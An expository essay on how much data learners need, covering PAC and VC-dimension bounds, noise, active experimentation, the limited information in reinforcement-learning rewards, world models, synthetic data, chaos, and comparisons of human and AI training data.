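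Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis found a better measure of a class than its size. The VC dimension of a class is the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. For thresholds, this number is one, because a threshold can be set to make a single temperature either safe or unsafe, but no threshold makes the hotter of two temperatures safe and the cooler one unsafe.

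The VC dimension is four for rules that label points on a chart "yes" if they fall inside an upright rectangle and "no" otherwise. From any five points, we can choose a leftmost, a rightmost, a highest and a lowest one. Any upright rectangle that contains those points also contains the rest, so no such rule can label them "yes" and a remaining point "no".

The VC dimension often equals the number of adjustable parameters, but it can be far larger. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give a class of rules based on a sine wave that has one parameter and an infinite VC dimension, because a wave that oscillates fast enough can fit any labels on suitably chosen points. No number of examples guarantees success with such a class, because a rule can fit them all and still predict new ones badly.

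The VC dimension *d* also sets a minimum. Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, combines two lower bounds from 1989. For *ε* up to 1/8 and *δ* up to 1/100, every learner needs at least

max { (*d* − 1)/(32*ε*), ((1 − *ε*)/*ε*) ln(1/*δ*) }

examples to have a guarantee that covers every rule in the class and every way of drawing the inputs. This applies to any learner, however intelligent and however fast its computer. Hanneke then proved that a learner can match the minimum up to a constant factor, by taking a majority vote among rules trained on overlapping parts of the data.

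An example shows why intelligence can't get a learner below a limit of this kind. Suppose 96 per cent of a hospital's patients have one familiar illness, and the other 4 per cent each have one of 1,000 equally rare illnesses. Each rare illness responds to either drug A or drug B, and knowing the right drug for one doesn't help predict the right drug for another. There are 2<sup>1000</sup> possible rules, and the set of rules has a VC dimension of 1,000. A learner reads the records of random patients, each of which includes the right drug.

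Each rare illness appears once in 25,000 records. After 17,300 records, about half of the rare illnesses still haven't appeared, and the learner can only guess which drug treats them. These unseen illnesses account for 2 per cent of patients, and half the guesses are wrong, so the error is still 1 per cent. Hanneke's formula gives a lower minimum, about 3,100, because it must hold for every class with this VC dimension. The finite-class formula shows that about 70,000 records are enough for a learner that picks any rule that fits. A perfect reasoner would still need at least 17,300, about a quarter as many.

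This limit applies only if any of the 2<sup>1000</sup> rules might be true. A pharmacologist who knows that the illnesses fall into ten families, and that the same drug works for every illness in a family, has only 2<sup>10</sup> rules to consider and needs at most about 1,150 records.

The limit is also a poor guide to how much data neural networks need. A network's VC dimension grows with its number of parameters. If a network with a billion parameters had a VC dimension of a billion, it would need at least about 3 billion examples to reach 1 per cent error. Networks often generalise well from far fewer. *Computational irreducibility and the limits of optimization* (Grigoryan, 2026) attributes this partly to their preference for simple rules. The lower bound is still true, but it applies to the hardest rule in the class, which people rarely ask networks to learn.

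### Noise

So far we have assumed that every label is correct. When labels are partly random, the learner has to average out the randomness, which can take far more data. Suppose a coin lands heads either 50 or 51 per cent of the time, and both are equally likely. After 10,000 flips, the share of heads typically differs from the true figure by half a percentage point. Someone who guesses 51 when the share exceeds 50.5 per cent, and 50 otherwise, will be wrong about one time in six. Reducing that error rate to 5 per cent takes about 27,000 flips.

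No method of analysis can avoid this. Each flip gives at most about 0.00007 bits of information about which coin it is, and choosing between two equally likely coins takes one bit, so a learner needs at least about 14,000 flips to be nearly certain. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove a similar limit for coins that land heads 49.5 and 50.5 per cent of the time. With fewer than about 16,000 flips, every method has at least a 1 per cent risk of error on one of the two coins.

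The same arithmetic applies to drug trials. Suppose about half of patients survive an illness and a drug might raise survival by one percentage point. The trial has to estimate two survival rates, with and without the drug, while the coin's rate is compared with a known figure, so the trial needs about four times as many patients in total as the coin needs flips. A more informative measurement, such as the amount of virus in the blood, might reduce the number, but only if it reliably predicts survival.

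Without noise, the number of examples grows roughly in proportion to 1/*ε*. With noise, the learner can only aim to come within *ε* of the best rule in its class, and in the worst case the number grows as

(*d* + ln(1/*δ*)) / *ε*<sup>2</sup>

Halving the permitted gap therefore quadruples the data. A cleverer learner also helps less when the data are noisy. According to *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026), picking the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on the data is then as good as possible, up to a constant factor. Without noise, a learner that must pick a rule from the class can need more data by a factor of about ln(1/*ε*), which Hanneke's majority vote avoids.

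### Choosing what to observe

A learner that can choose its observations may need far fewer. Suppose the alloy's failure temperature lies on a scale from 0 to 1, and a laboratory wants to locate it to within 0.001. It can test a bar at 0.5, then at 0.25 or 0.75 depending on the result, and so on. Each test halves the remaining range, so ten tests reduce it to 1/1,024.

With tests at random temperatures, the nearest results on each side of the threshold are still about 0.001 away on average after 1,000 tests. By then, about 998 in 1,000 new tests are wasted, because they fall outside the remaining gap and their results are predictable. Locating the threshold a thousand times more precisely takes only ten more tests if the learner chooses the temperatures, but a thousand times as many if they are random.

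In other problems the advantage nearly disappears. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 compounds cures an infection, and the failures give no hint about which. Testing them in any order takes about 500 tests on average, and picking at random with repeats takes about 1,000, so choosing saves only a factor of two. The VC dimension doesn't reveal this difference, since it is one both for thresholds and for rules that pick out a single compound. (A learner that predicts failure for every compound is right 99.9 per cent of the time, so by the standards of PAC learning it has almost nothing left to learn. It just hasn't found the cure.)

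The hospital example falls in between. A learner that could ask about particular illnesses would need to ask for the right drug for only 500 of the rare ones to reduce its error to 1 per cent, compared with 17,300 records if they were chosen at random. But the number of questions still grows in proportion to the number of illnesses, because the right drug for one illness gives no information about the others.

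Noise can also remove the advantage. If each test of the alloy gives the wrong result one time in ten, repeating every test a few times preserves most of the saving. But if bars near the threshold fail almost at random, say 51 per cent of the time just above it and 49 per cent just below, the learner needs thousands of tests even at a perfectly chosen temperature. With a single coin, the learner has nothing to choose, because every flip is equally informative.

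A chemist might still find the cure quickly by mixing compounds. If any mixture containing the cure works, whatever else is in it, the chemist can test 500 compounds together, then 250 from whichever half contains the cure, and finish after ten tests. Here the saving comes from being able to run a different kind of experiment.

### Working out what causes what

The same thing happens when a learner wants to know which variables cause which. If two quantities rise and fall together, the first may cause the second, or the second the first, and more observations of those two alone may never show which. But if an experimenter sets the first quantity at random and the second still varies with it, the first is a cause of the second.

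Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, calculated how many experiments it takes to work out the whole network of causes among *N* variables. If each experiment can randomise only one variable, *N* − 1 experiments are enough, and in the worst case no strategy needs fewer, even one that uses earlier results to choose the next experiment. About log<sub>2</sub>(*N*) + 1 are enough if each experiment can randomise any number of variables independently.

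The method resembles mixing compounds. With eight variables, numbered in binary from 000 to 111, the first experiment randomises the four whose first digit is 1, the second those whose second digit is 1, and the third those whose third digit is 1. Any two variables differ in at least one digit, so at least one experiment randomises one of them and leaves the other alone. If the other responds, the direction of influence is clear. If it doesn't, either the influence runs the opposite way or the two have no direct connection. A fourth experiment, in which nothing is randomised, distinguishes these possibilities, so the method needs four experiments instead of seven.

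The saving grows quickly with the number of variables. For 1,024 variables, the count is 1,023 experiments if each changes one variable, 319 if each may change up to eight (by Eberhardt and colleagues' formula for intermediate cases), and 11 if each may change any number. So if two laboratories know nothing about a set of genes beforehand, and one can switch off hundreds at once while the other must switch them off one at a time, the first has an advantage that no amount of intelligence could give the second.

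These results assume that the variables have no hidden common causes and don't influence each other in loops, which are strong assumptions about a living cell. They also assume that each experiment shows exactly which variables are statistically related. In practice, an experiment has to include enough cells or patients to separate weak effects from noise, so 11 experiments might still need many thousands of observations. Changing hundreds of genes at once might also kill the cell.

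### Learning by acting

In reinforcement learning, the learner's actions determine what it sees next as well as what reward it gets. Theorists often describe its world as *S* situations, with a choice of *A* actions in each. Suppose the total reward per attempt lies between 0 and 1, and the learner must come within *ε* of the best possible average. The standard lower bound on the number of attempts is then of the order of

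*S* × *A* / *ε*<sup>2</sup>

with a further factor of ln(1/*δ*) for confidence.

Suppose a casino has 1,000 rooms, each with ten levers. In each room, nine levers pay out 50 per cent of the time and one pays out 60 per cent. On each attempt, the learner is put in a random room and pulls one lever. Because payouts are random, it takes on the order of 100 pulls to tell a 60 per cent lever from a 50 per cent one. With ten levers in each of 1,000 rooms, the learner needs on the order of a million attempts to find all the best levers.

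The calculation assumes that observing one room gives no information about another. Go has more than 10<sup>170</sup> legal positions, so a program that had to learn each position separately would never finish. Programs master the game because good moves are usually similar in similar positions, and their networks can use this.

The formula also assumes that the learner can see which situation it is in. If it can't, it may need far more tries. For example, a combination lock might require 20 steps in order, with ten possible actions at each step, and give a reward only if all 20 are right. If nothing along the way shows whether a step was right, the learner may have to try all 10<sup>20</sup> sequences, which would take about 3 million years at a million tries per second. In general, for a lock with *L* steps and *A* possible actions at each step, the lower bound on the number of tries is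 of the order of *A*<sup>*L*</sup>.

If a wrong action visibly jams the lock, the learner needs at most 200 tries, because it can find the right action for each step before moving on to the next. The reward is the same in both versions, but the learner does better in the second because it sees more than the reward.

A prior also helps enormously here. A learner that picks actions at random has a 10 per cent chance of getting each step right, and so one chance in 10<sup>20</sup> of opening the lock. If earlier experience raises its chance at each step to 50 per cent, it succeeds about once in a million tries, and at 90 per cent, about once in eight. Training on text raises a language model's chances in the same way before reinforcement learning begins.

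### At most one bit per attempt

Even after a learner starts succeeding, a pass/fail reward tells it very little. If the probability of success is *p*, the average information in the result is

−*p* log<sub>2</sub> *p* − (1 − *p*) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*)

bits. This is largest when *p* is one half, where it equals exactly one bit. When success comes once in 1,000 attempts, it is about 0.011 bits. A success then supplies about ten bits, but it is rare, and each of the 999 expected failures supplies only about 0.0014. A learner that succeeds 999 times in 1,000 also gets only 0.011 bits per attempt, so making a fairly reliable system extremely reliable can be slow too.

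By contrast, someone who demonstrates the right sequence for the 20-step lock gives the learner all 66 bits of information at once. A learner with only pass/fail results would need at least 66 attempts to get that much, even if every attempt had an even chance of success.

*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), from the AI developer Thinking Machines Lab, applied this kind of calculation to language models. It studied LoRA, a technique that leaves a model's own parameters unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. The lab had a model make 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 mathematics problems. At one bit per attempt, the rewards could supply at most 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. The smallest LoRA version had about 3 million trainable parameters, and it learned as well as a version in which all the model's parameters could be trained.

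One would expect this result if the rewards supply very little information, but it doesn't show how little. Thinking Machines Lab cites earlier work in which networks stored about two bits per parameter. At that rate, 3 million parameters could hold nearly 20 times the supposed maximum, so the result would probably have been the same if each attempt had supplied several bits.

The theoretical argument is stronger, but it covers only one family of methods, policy gradients. After each attempt, these methods make the actions taken more or less likely, depending on how far the reward was above or below average. The model generated those actions itself, so only the reward adds information about what the task requires. If the reward can take only two values, each attempt adds at most one bit of that information.

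In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the philosopher Toby Ord compared how much information models get from reinforcement learning and from ordinary training on text. In ordinary training, each token a model learns to predict supplies at most about 16 bits early on and, he estimates, about three bits later. In reinforcement learning, a model may write more than 10,000 tokens before it gets a single bit. Ord guesses that the number is a million for tasks that take people an hour or more. He concludes that reinforcement learning provides a thousand to a million times less information for the same amount of computation.

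The exact ratio is uncertain. Thinking Machines Lab estimates that text carries about one bit per token rather than three. Ord also stresses that these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that some bits are more valuable than others. Learning whether a proof was correct helps a mathematics model more than learning the exact wording of a hasty forum comment. He suggests that reinforcement learning has succeeded so well despite its low limit because it teaches narrow skills in depth, and he expects these skills to transfer less to other subjects. Counting bits can't confirm this hypothesis, because a single bit might strengthen a habit that is useful in many subjects.

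In a follow-up, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimated from OpenAI's published results that reinforcement learning needs about 10,000 times more computation to match the gain from using 100 times more computation per answer. The research organisation Epoch AI replied, in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), that there is little data on scaling reinforcement learning and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly.

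Both of Ord's comparisons are about computation, which a company can buy. When each attempt is a program that a computer can check, a company can run millions of attempts, even if it learns only one bit from each, but nobody can run millions of drug trials. Thinking Machines Lab notes that DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model on about 5.3 million attempts.

A learner that records only whether an attempt passed or failed gets at most one bit from it. Partial credit can provide more, though Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from a finer score. Thinking Machines Lab points to another option, training the learner to predict everything it observes so that it builds a world model, a learned simulator of its environment. A chemist whose reaction fails may see that the mixture turned brown at 60 degrees and gave off a gas, and can use these observations to plan the next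 attempt.

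## What computation can and cannot supply in place of data

A chemist with an accurate simulator of reactions could try some of them on a computer instead of at the bench. How many bench experiments this saves depends on where the simulator comes from. People can write an exact simulator for a board game, because it only has to follow the rules.

AlphaZero, DeepMind's 2017 successor to AlphaGo Zero, shows how far computation can replace human data. DeepMind gave it the rules of chess but no human games. Its network estimated which side was winning and which moves were worth examining, and a search used those estimates to pick better moves than the network could alone. Training then adjusted the network to better predict the search's choices and the games' results. In about nine hours, on thousands of specialised chips, AlphaZero played some 44 million games against itself, which would take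 a person playing ten games a day about 12,000 years.

Self-play left gaps in the program's skill even with unlimited practice, because it explores only the positions that the program's own style of play leads to. In 2023 the amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games of Go against a program trained in much the same way as AlphaZero. He slowly encircled its stones, a tactic that another program had discovered by searching for weaknesses.

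### Practising in a learned world model

A system that isn't given the exact rules can try to learn them. EfficientZero V2, a game-playing program from 2024, learns to predict what will happen after a joystick move, and what reward the move will bring, from the current screen. It then uses these predictions to search ahead, much as AlphaZero does in chess. The standard test allows about two hours of play on each of 26 old Atari games. A score of 0 matches random play, and 1 matches a human tester. EfficientZero V2 averaged 2.43, with a median of 1.29.

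That is an impressive result for a program that starts each game from scratch, while the human testers already knew what a ladder or a ball was. But the average is nearly twice the median, so a few games with enormous scores account for much of the average. Programs of this kind also do very badly at Private Eye, a detective game with rare rewards. If two hours of play almost never produce a reward, the world model has little data from which to learn how to get one.

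Dreamer 4, a DeepMind system from 2025, learned Minecraft without playing the real game during training. It learned a simulator of the game from about 2,500 hours of recordings, which included the players' mouse and keyboard actions, and practised inside the simulator. When tested in the real game, it found diamonds in fewer than one game in a hundred. Finding them takes more than 20,000 actions from the start of a game. It was far more reliable at the earlier steps, such as making stone tools.

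A learned simulator is reliable only in situations similar to those in its training data. Elsewhere its predictions are guesses, and a system that practises in the simulator long enough may find a strategy that works only because a guess is wrong. More computation then makes the system better at exploiting the mistake. Dreamer 4 also learned from people who already knew how to play Minecraft, so its 2,500 hours of recordings contained a lot of human skill, whereas no comparable recordings exist for a drug that nobody has taken.

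### Getting more out of a fixed amount of text

Language models usually learn from text, and running a simulator can't supply more of it. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how good a model could get from a fixed amount of text with unlimited computation. Using 200 million tokens of web text, they first tried making more passes over the text and using a larger network. With too many passes or parameters, the network fitted chance patterns in its training text, and its predictions on new text got worse.

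The first improvement was much stronger weight decay. At every training step, weight decay pulls each parameter slightly towards zero, so a parameter stays large only if the data keep pushing it there. Weight decay works like the penalty on higher powers in Wilson's polynomials. The best setting for the largest networks was about 30 times the usual one, and with that setting larger networks again did better than smaller ones.

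The second improvement was ensembling, or training several networks from different random starting points and averaging their predictions. An average of three networks with 300 million parameters each beat the best result that Kim and colleagues projected for a single network of any size. One explanation, from earlier theoretical work, is that a text contains several kinds of clue to the next word, and each network tends to learn to use only one kind, which varies from network to network.

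They measured the gains by how much more text the ordinary method would need to do equally well:

| Method, with 200 million tokens | Loss | Data saving in the limit | Data saving actually measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, tuned | 3.75 | – | – |
| Strong weight decay, one network | 3.43 (limit) | 2.29-fold | 2.09-fold |
| Strong weight decay and ensembling | 3.17 (limit) | 5.17-fold | 3.75-fold |

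Loss measures how poorly the network predicts new text. A loss of 3.75 means that the network gives the correct next token a typical probability of 2.4 per cent, and a loss of 3.17 means 4.2 per cent.

The 5.17-fold figure is therefore an extrapolation to infinitely many infinitely large networks. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve to ensembles of up to five networks, extended it to infinity, and fitted a second curve to four such estimates for networks of different sizes. The 3.75-fold saving is more reliable because it came from five real networks with 1.4 billion parameters each. The researchers found similar savings when they repeated the exercise with up to 1.6 billion tokens. Their prediction that the saving will persist at larger scales is plausible, but leading models are trained on thousands of times more text.

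An ensemble takes a lot of computation to use, since every member has to run. But a single small network kept 83 per cent of the benefit of an eight-network ensemble when it was trained partly on text the ensemble had written. More surprisingly, a network trained on a mixture of real text and the output of another network of the same size did better than the network that produced the output.

In the most dramatic result, Kim and colleagues took Llama 3.2, a Meta model with 3 billion parameters already trained on an enormous amount of text, and trained it further on mathematics. Its average score on three tests started at 24 per cent. One ordinary pass over 4 billion tokens of mathematical text raised this to 31 per cent. Smaller training batches and repeated passes raised it to 36 per cent, though stronger weight decay didn't help here. An ensemble of eight such models scored almost 41 per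 cent. Ordinary training on the full 73 billion tokens reached only 39 per cent, so Kim and colleagues claim a 17.5-fold saving in data. But this compares eight models with one, and an ensemble trained on the full 73 billion tokens might well have done better still.

NanoGPT Slowrun, an open contest organised by the company Q Labs, poses the same problem. Entrants get 100 million tokens and may use as much computation as they like. Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, started from an ensemble of eight models, each trained for 32 passes, which was already about ten times as data-efficient as the contest's reference recipe. Their method saves many copies of a model during a single long training run, pushing the model away from its current state after each save so that the next copy is different. Each later copy also learns from the predictions of the one before. The method then weights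 the copies according to how well they predict held-out text together, an approach loosely inspired by Solomonoff's weighted average of programs.

With the same 256 passes, this raised data efficiency from about 10-fold to about 12-fold. Increasing the passes to 960 raised it only to about 12.9-fold. The models had then processed the equivalent of 96 billion tokens to learn what the reference recipe would learn from about 1.3 billion fresh ones. More computation clearly helped, but further gains required large and increasing amounts of it. The 12.9 can't be compared directly with Kim and colleagues' 5.17 because the two figures use different baselines.

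### Synthetic text and artificial worlds

A developer can also use computation to produce new training data. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a method that exploits connections between documents, such as the paper that introduced the transformer and a program that implements it. Ordinary training mostly treats the two separately. The method works in three steps:

1. It finds pairs of related documents in the training text.
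2. It trains a model to write one document of a pair when given the other.
3. It runs that model over the whole collection to generate a large new one.

*Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025) tested this on a model with 3 billion parameters and up to a trillion tokens, holding computation equal, and reports that it worked. The generated text went well beyond paraphrase and presumably helped by spelling out relationships that the original documents left implicit.

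Language models can also be trained first on data that have nothing to do with language. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that change step by step, each according to its neighbours. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) generated grids whose update rules came from random neural networks, and trained language models on 164 million tokens of this data before any text. They reported up to 6 per cent better language modelling, a larger gain than from starting with 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text. The grids contain no facts about English, so if they help, they must do so by teaching general habits, such as working out a hidden rule from its effects, and computation would then be supplying part of the prior.

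This result didn't hold up well. Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, repeated one of the experiments and found a 5.4 per cent gain. They then changed the size of some of the random numbers the network starts with. This improved the version trained only on text by 9 per cent, and the advantage of the automata disappeared. In tests at equal computation, training on automata or other artificial data never gave better predictions of ordinary text than training on the text itself. Even with only 100 million tokens of text available, training on them again worked better than using artificial data.

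Stern and colleagues found that adding artificial data to the usual training helped when they had only 50 or 100 million tokens of text, but not when they had a billion. Their models had fewer than a billion parameters. Larger models might behave differently, but the researchers saw no sign of that in how the results changed with scale. The models also quickly forgot the artificial data once training on text began. Computation can apparently supply some of the general habits that models learn from text, but models learn them from text so efficiently that this rarely matters.

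### No new facts, but more usable ones

A network that improves by reading another network's output seems to get something for nothing. Information theory has a rule against this, the data processing inequality. If *W* is the thing someone wants to know, *X* is the data, and *Y* is anything computed from *X*, then

*I*(*Y*; *W*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *W*)

where *I* is the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. No amount of processing 900 random phone numbers will reveal the other 100.

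Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that the rule assumes a learner with unlimited computation. Such a learner could work out everything AlphaZero discovered from the rules of chess alone. To a learner with limited computation, a trained network that can identify good positions is very different from a page of rules.

They propose a measure of what a limited learner can get from data. Among all programs that run within a time limit *T*, take the program *P* that makes this total as small as possible:

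length of *P* + average of log<sub>2</sub>(1/*P*(*X*))

The first term, called the *epiplexity*, is the length of the best program in bits. It measures the structure that the learner can find in the time available. The second term is the number of bits needed to record the data with the program's help, and it measures what still looks random. Coin tosses have almost no epiplexity, because no program improves on guessing. The sequence 010101… also has almost none, because a tiny program captures it completely.

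Finzi and colleagues used cellular automata even simpler than Lee's to show that computation can create structure of this kind. A row of 64 cells, each 0 or 1, changes 48 times according to a fixed rule, and a language model has to predict the final row from the first. Under rule 15, the model learned the task almost at once. Under rule 30, it made no progress, and the final rows were effectively random to the model. Under rule 54, it kept improving as it got more computation, and it learned a lot of structure in the process. The three rules are equally short and take equally little computation to run, so a developer who generates synthetic data can use the same amount of computation to produce something trivial, useless or instructive.

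The order of the data also affects what a model learns. In another experiment, models read records of chess games. Some saw the moves before the final position, and others saw the final position first. The second order is harder because the model has to work out how the game could have reached that position. With enough computation, models trained on the second order made worse predictions but learned more structure.

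Epiplexity doesn't measure whether the structure is useful. A model could learn a great deal about rule 54 and be no better at medicine. But the distinction explains how AlphaZero could learn so much without contradicting the data processing inequality, since the rules of chess determine the answer to every question about chess. There is no comparable set of rules for answering questions about a new virus.

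### Patterns that are cheap to observe and hard to find

Sometimes the data determine the answer, but computation still can't find it. In the standard example, *noisy parity*, a panel has 1,000 switches and one lamp. The lamp lights up when an odd number of switches in some unknown subset are on, except that one time in ten it shows the wrong result. A learner sees random settings of the switches, each with the state of the lamp.

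There are 2<sup>1000</sup> possible subsets, so identifying the right one takes 1,000 bits. Each observation supplies about 0.53 bits, so at least 1,900 observations are necessary, and a few thousand will almost certainly leave only one plausible subset. If the lamp were never wrong, ordinary algebra would find the subset in about a billion steps, which a laptop can do in a second or so.

The algebra no longer works when some of the observations are wrong. The learner could pick 1,000 observations and hope that they are all correct, but the chance of that is 0.9<sup>1000</sup>, or about one in 6 × 10<sup>45</sup>. Better methods exist, but nobody could run them on a problem this size. The learner also can't improve a guess step by step, because a guess that is wrong about one switch matches the lamp half the time, just like a guess that is wrong about 500. This is the same difficulty as with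 the lock without a display, except that here the learner has all the information it needs.

Either a better prior or permission to set the switches would spare the learner a calculation that no computer could finish. If the learner knew that only three switches mattered, it would have only about 166 million subsets to check, which a computer could do easily. If it could set the switches itself, it could turn on one at a time and look at the lamp 15 times for each. Those 15,000 observations would take an afternoon and, as long as the lamp's mistakes are independent, would identify the whole subset with a probability of about 97 per cent.

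Cryptography relies on the same gap between having information and being able to use it. A secure generator turns a short secret key, say 256 bits, into a long stream of digits that looks random. A few hundred digits of the stream are usually enough to determine the key, but no known method of finding it is much better than trying all 2<sup>256</sup> keys. Finzi and colleagues prove that if such generators exist, their output has almost no epiplexity for any learner whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. More data wouldn't help such a learner. Nobody has proved that secure generators exist, although many people have tried to break the ones in use.

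People design these generators to be unlearnable, so they are weak evidence about nature, whose rules were not designed that way. Rule 30 is a little more worrying, because it is simple and nobody designed it to be hard to learn. In one test, a network learned to run eight steps of rule 30 forwards about as well as possible, but consistently fell short when it had to work backwards from the result. Inferring causes from effects may sometimes be hard in the same way, even with perfect data.

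### Chaos

In chaotic systems, tiny differences at the start grow into large ones. A simple example starts with a number between 0 and 1, doubles it, drops the whole-number part, and repeats. In binary, each step deletes the first digit after the point. Someone who has measured the starting number to 20 binary digits therefore knows nothing about the value after 20 steps. Forecasting one step further requires measuring one more digit, which a faster computer can't supply.

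More generally, if small errors double at a steady rate,

forecast length = doubling time × log<sub>2</sub>(largest tolerable error / initial error)

Measuring a thousand times more precisely buys only about ten extra doubling times.

A 2023 project on chaos at AI Impacts, a research organisation, used pinball to make the same point about superintelligence. If each bounce multiplies an error by five, an error the width of an atom grows to about two centimetres, roughly the size of the ball, in 12 bounces. No intelligence could predict a long run of bounces from any realistic measurement of the start.

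Better measurements extend weather forecasts by less than the formula suggests. Small errors in large weather patterns double in roughly two days, so by the formula, measurements a thousand times more accurate would add about 20 days to a forecast. But errors in small features, such as single storm clouds, grow much faster and spread to the larger patterns. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that this limits how far ahead detailed forecasts can reach, however fine the measurements, and meteorologists commonly put the limit at around two weeks. Forecasts could still improve within that limit. In 2023, DeepMind's GraphCast, trained on about 40 years of past weather, produced ten-day forecasts in about a minute and beat the leading conventional system on most measures.

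Averages can also be predicted in a chaotic system. London will be warmer in July than in January, for example, though nobody can say whether it will rain there on a given day next July. A learner that needs only the averages may not need precise measurements. Markets and people may be harder to predict than the weather, because they can react to the forecast.

### Whether hard problems keep AI weak

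Some critics of AI risk have argued that computational difficulty would limit the impact of superintelligence. The technologist Ramez Naam argues that most interesting problems become disproportionately harder as they grow, so an AI far more capable than a person could solve only slightly larger problems, gain slightly more from them, and change the world only slightly.

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, disputes nearly every step of this argument. The hardness results are mostly about exact answers to the worst cases, but in practice people accept good approximate answers to ordinary cases. One program found a round trip through 1,904,711 cities that is within 0.05 per cent of the shortest possible. The theory also ignores fixed differences in speed, and an AI could have much better hardware and software than a brain and gain more of both every year.

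This second reply is stronger for some problems than for others. If the computation needed to solve a problem grows with the square of its size, a million times more computation can solve problems a thousand times larger. But if the computation needed doubles with every added element, the same increase can handle only about 20 more elements.

Small advantages can also have large effects. Gwern compares Magnus Carlsen at his best with the strongest chess program of 2016. Based on their ratings, the program would be expected to score 94 per cent against him. If no game ended in a draw, it would win 99.8 per cent of five-game matches. Chess is a hard problem in the technical sense for both players, but this doesn't prevent the stronger one from winning almost every match.

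His most interesting reply is that a clever agent can change the problem. Warehouse owners who found robots bad at navigating put barcodes on the floor. Intelligence agencies often steal the key or bug the computer instead of breaking the cipher. He quotes a line about the weather usually attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann: "All processes that are unstable we shall control." A pinball player can't predict 12 bounces, but can redirect the ball with the flippers, and so only needs to see where it is going next.

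These arguments are convincing against Naam's conclusion, since humans face the same hard problems with slower hardware and still transformed the planet. They give less reason to think that intelligence can do without data. Noisy parity and good ciphers are hard in ordinary cases, not just the worst ones, and an approximately correct key does not decrypt a message. The workarounds that succeed, such as stealing the key or flipping the switches one at a time, replace computation with new observations. Control also depends on new observations, since the pinball player has to keep watching the ball. Gwern acknowledges that a serious case for limits on AI would need a detailed analysis of how data and sample efficiency translate into capability, and how capability translates into economic or military results.

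## How much data AI systems are trained on, compared with people

Language models are trained on far more words than people hear and read. In the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, host Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a person takes in about 2,000 words an hour, or roughly 200 million by adulthood. He puts the training data of leading models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, and calls the difference close to a million-fold. That figure is right for a model trained on 200 trillion tokens, but the difference is 100,000-fold for one trained on 20 trillion.

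*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) puts the number of words a child has encountered by age 13 at about 100 million. Michael Frank, a Stanford cognitive scientist quoted in *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026), says toddlers begin to produce sentences after about 10 to 30 million words.

| Learner | Words or tokens | Compared with a 13-year-old |
|---|---|---|
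| Toddler starting to form sentences | 10–30 million | 0.1–0.3 times |
| 13-year-old | 100 million | 1 |
| Adult of 18 | 200 million | 2 times |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 300 billion | 3,000 times |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 1.4 trillion | 14,000 times |
| Llama 3 (2024) | 15 trillion | 150,000 times |
| Leading models of 2026 (Patel's range) | tens to hundreds of trillions | 100,000 to millions of times |

The ratio of a model's training text to the language a child encounters grew fifty-fold between GPT-3 in 2020 and Llama 3 in 2024, though children presumably didn't learn any faster over that time. Developers used more text because it was available and improved their models, so the ratio partly reflects how much text a company can collect and pay to process.

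The million-fold figure also compares how much data each learner took in, not how much each would need to reach the same ability. A leading model can answer questions about tax law and organic chemistry in dozens of languages. Nobody has measured how much text a model would need to learn only what one adult knows, so the figure doesn't measure sample efficiency.

### Driving and operating robots

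A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Patel counts the 16 years before that as training too, and says that Tesla and Waymo have still needed 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data.

A rough calculation supports this for Tesla but not for Waymo. A sixteen-year-old has been awake for about 90,000 hours. Tesla's customers have driven some 10 billion miles with its supervised self-driving software, which at 30 miles an hour is 330 million hours, or about 3,700 times as many. Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles on their own, which at the same speed is about 75 times as many hours, though Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles. Neither figure is the amount of training data, since a company needn't train on every mile its cars drive. The cars also have to be much safer than a new driver.

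Another difference is that a car's network has to fit on the car's own computer. Tesla's Hardware 4 computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, which can hold at most 32 billion parameters at four bits each. Patel's figure for the human brain is 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. If a synapse is roughly equivalent to a parameter, the teenager's network is about 3,000 times larger than the car's.

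These differences make the comparison with a teenager less unfavorable to self-driving systems, but a gap remains. If the systems lacked only general experience, a company could train a network on years of video and simulated worlds, then teach it to drive with 20 hours of practice, but nobody has made that work.

Robots show the same pattern. According to Patel, a person can learn within hours to control an unfamiliar robot arm remotely. Companies have collected millions of hours of demonstrations in which people control robots this way, but robots that learn from them still can't do complex, open-ended tasks.

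### Models trained on as many words as a child hears

A fairer test trains a model on about as many words as a child encounters and checks what it learns. Researchers have held such a contest, the BabyLM Challenge, every year since 2023. Entrants may use 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the organisers' own collection contains speech to children, children's stories, film subtitles, adult dialogue and simplified Wikipedia articles. Speech to children makes up less than a third of the collection.

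In 2025 the organisers limited the number of words a model could read in training, counting repeats, to ten times the word limit. The year before, entrants had improved their models by going over the text many more times than that, which favoured teams with more computing power and is unlike how children learn. Many entrants presented the text in a planned order, as a school would. The most effective entries instead changed the network's design or what it learned to predict. According to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026), one of the 2025 winners trained its model to fill in words hidden from each passage and adjusted which words it hid as training went on.

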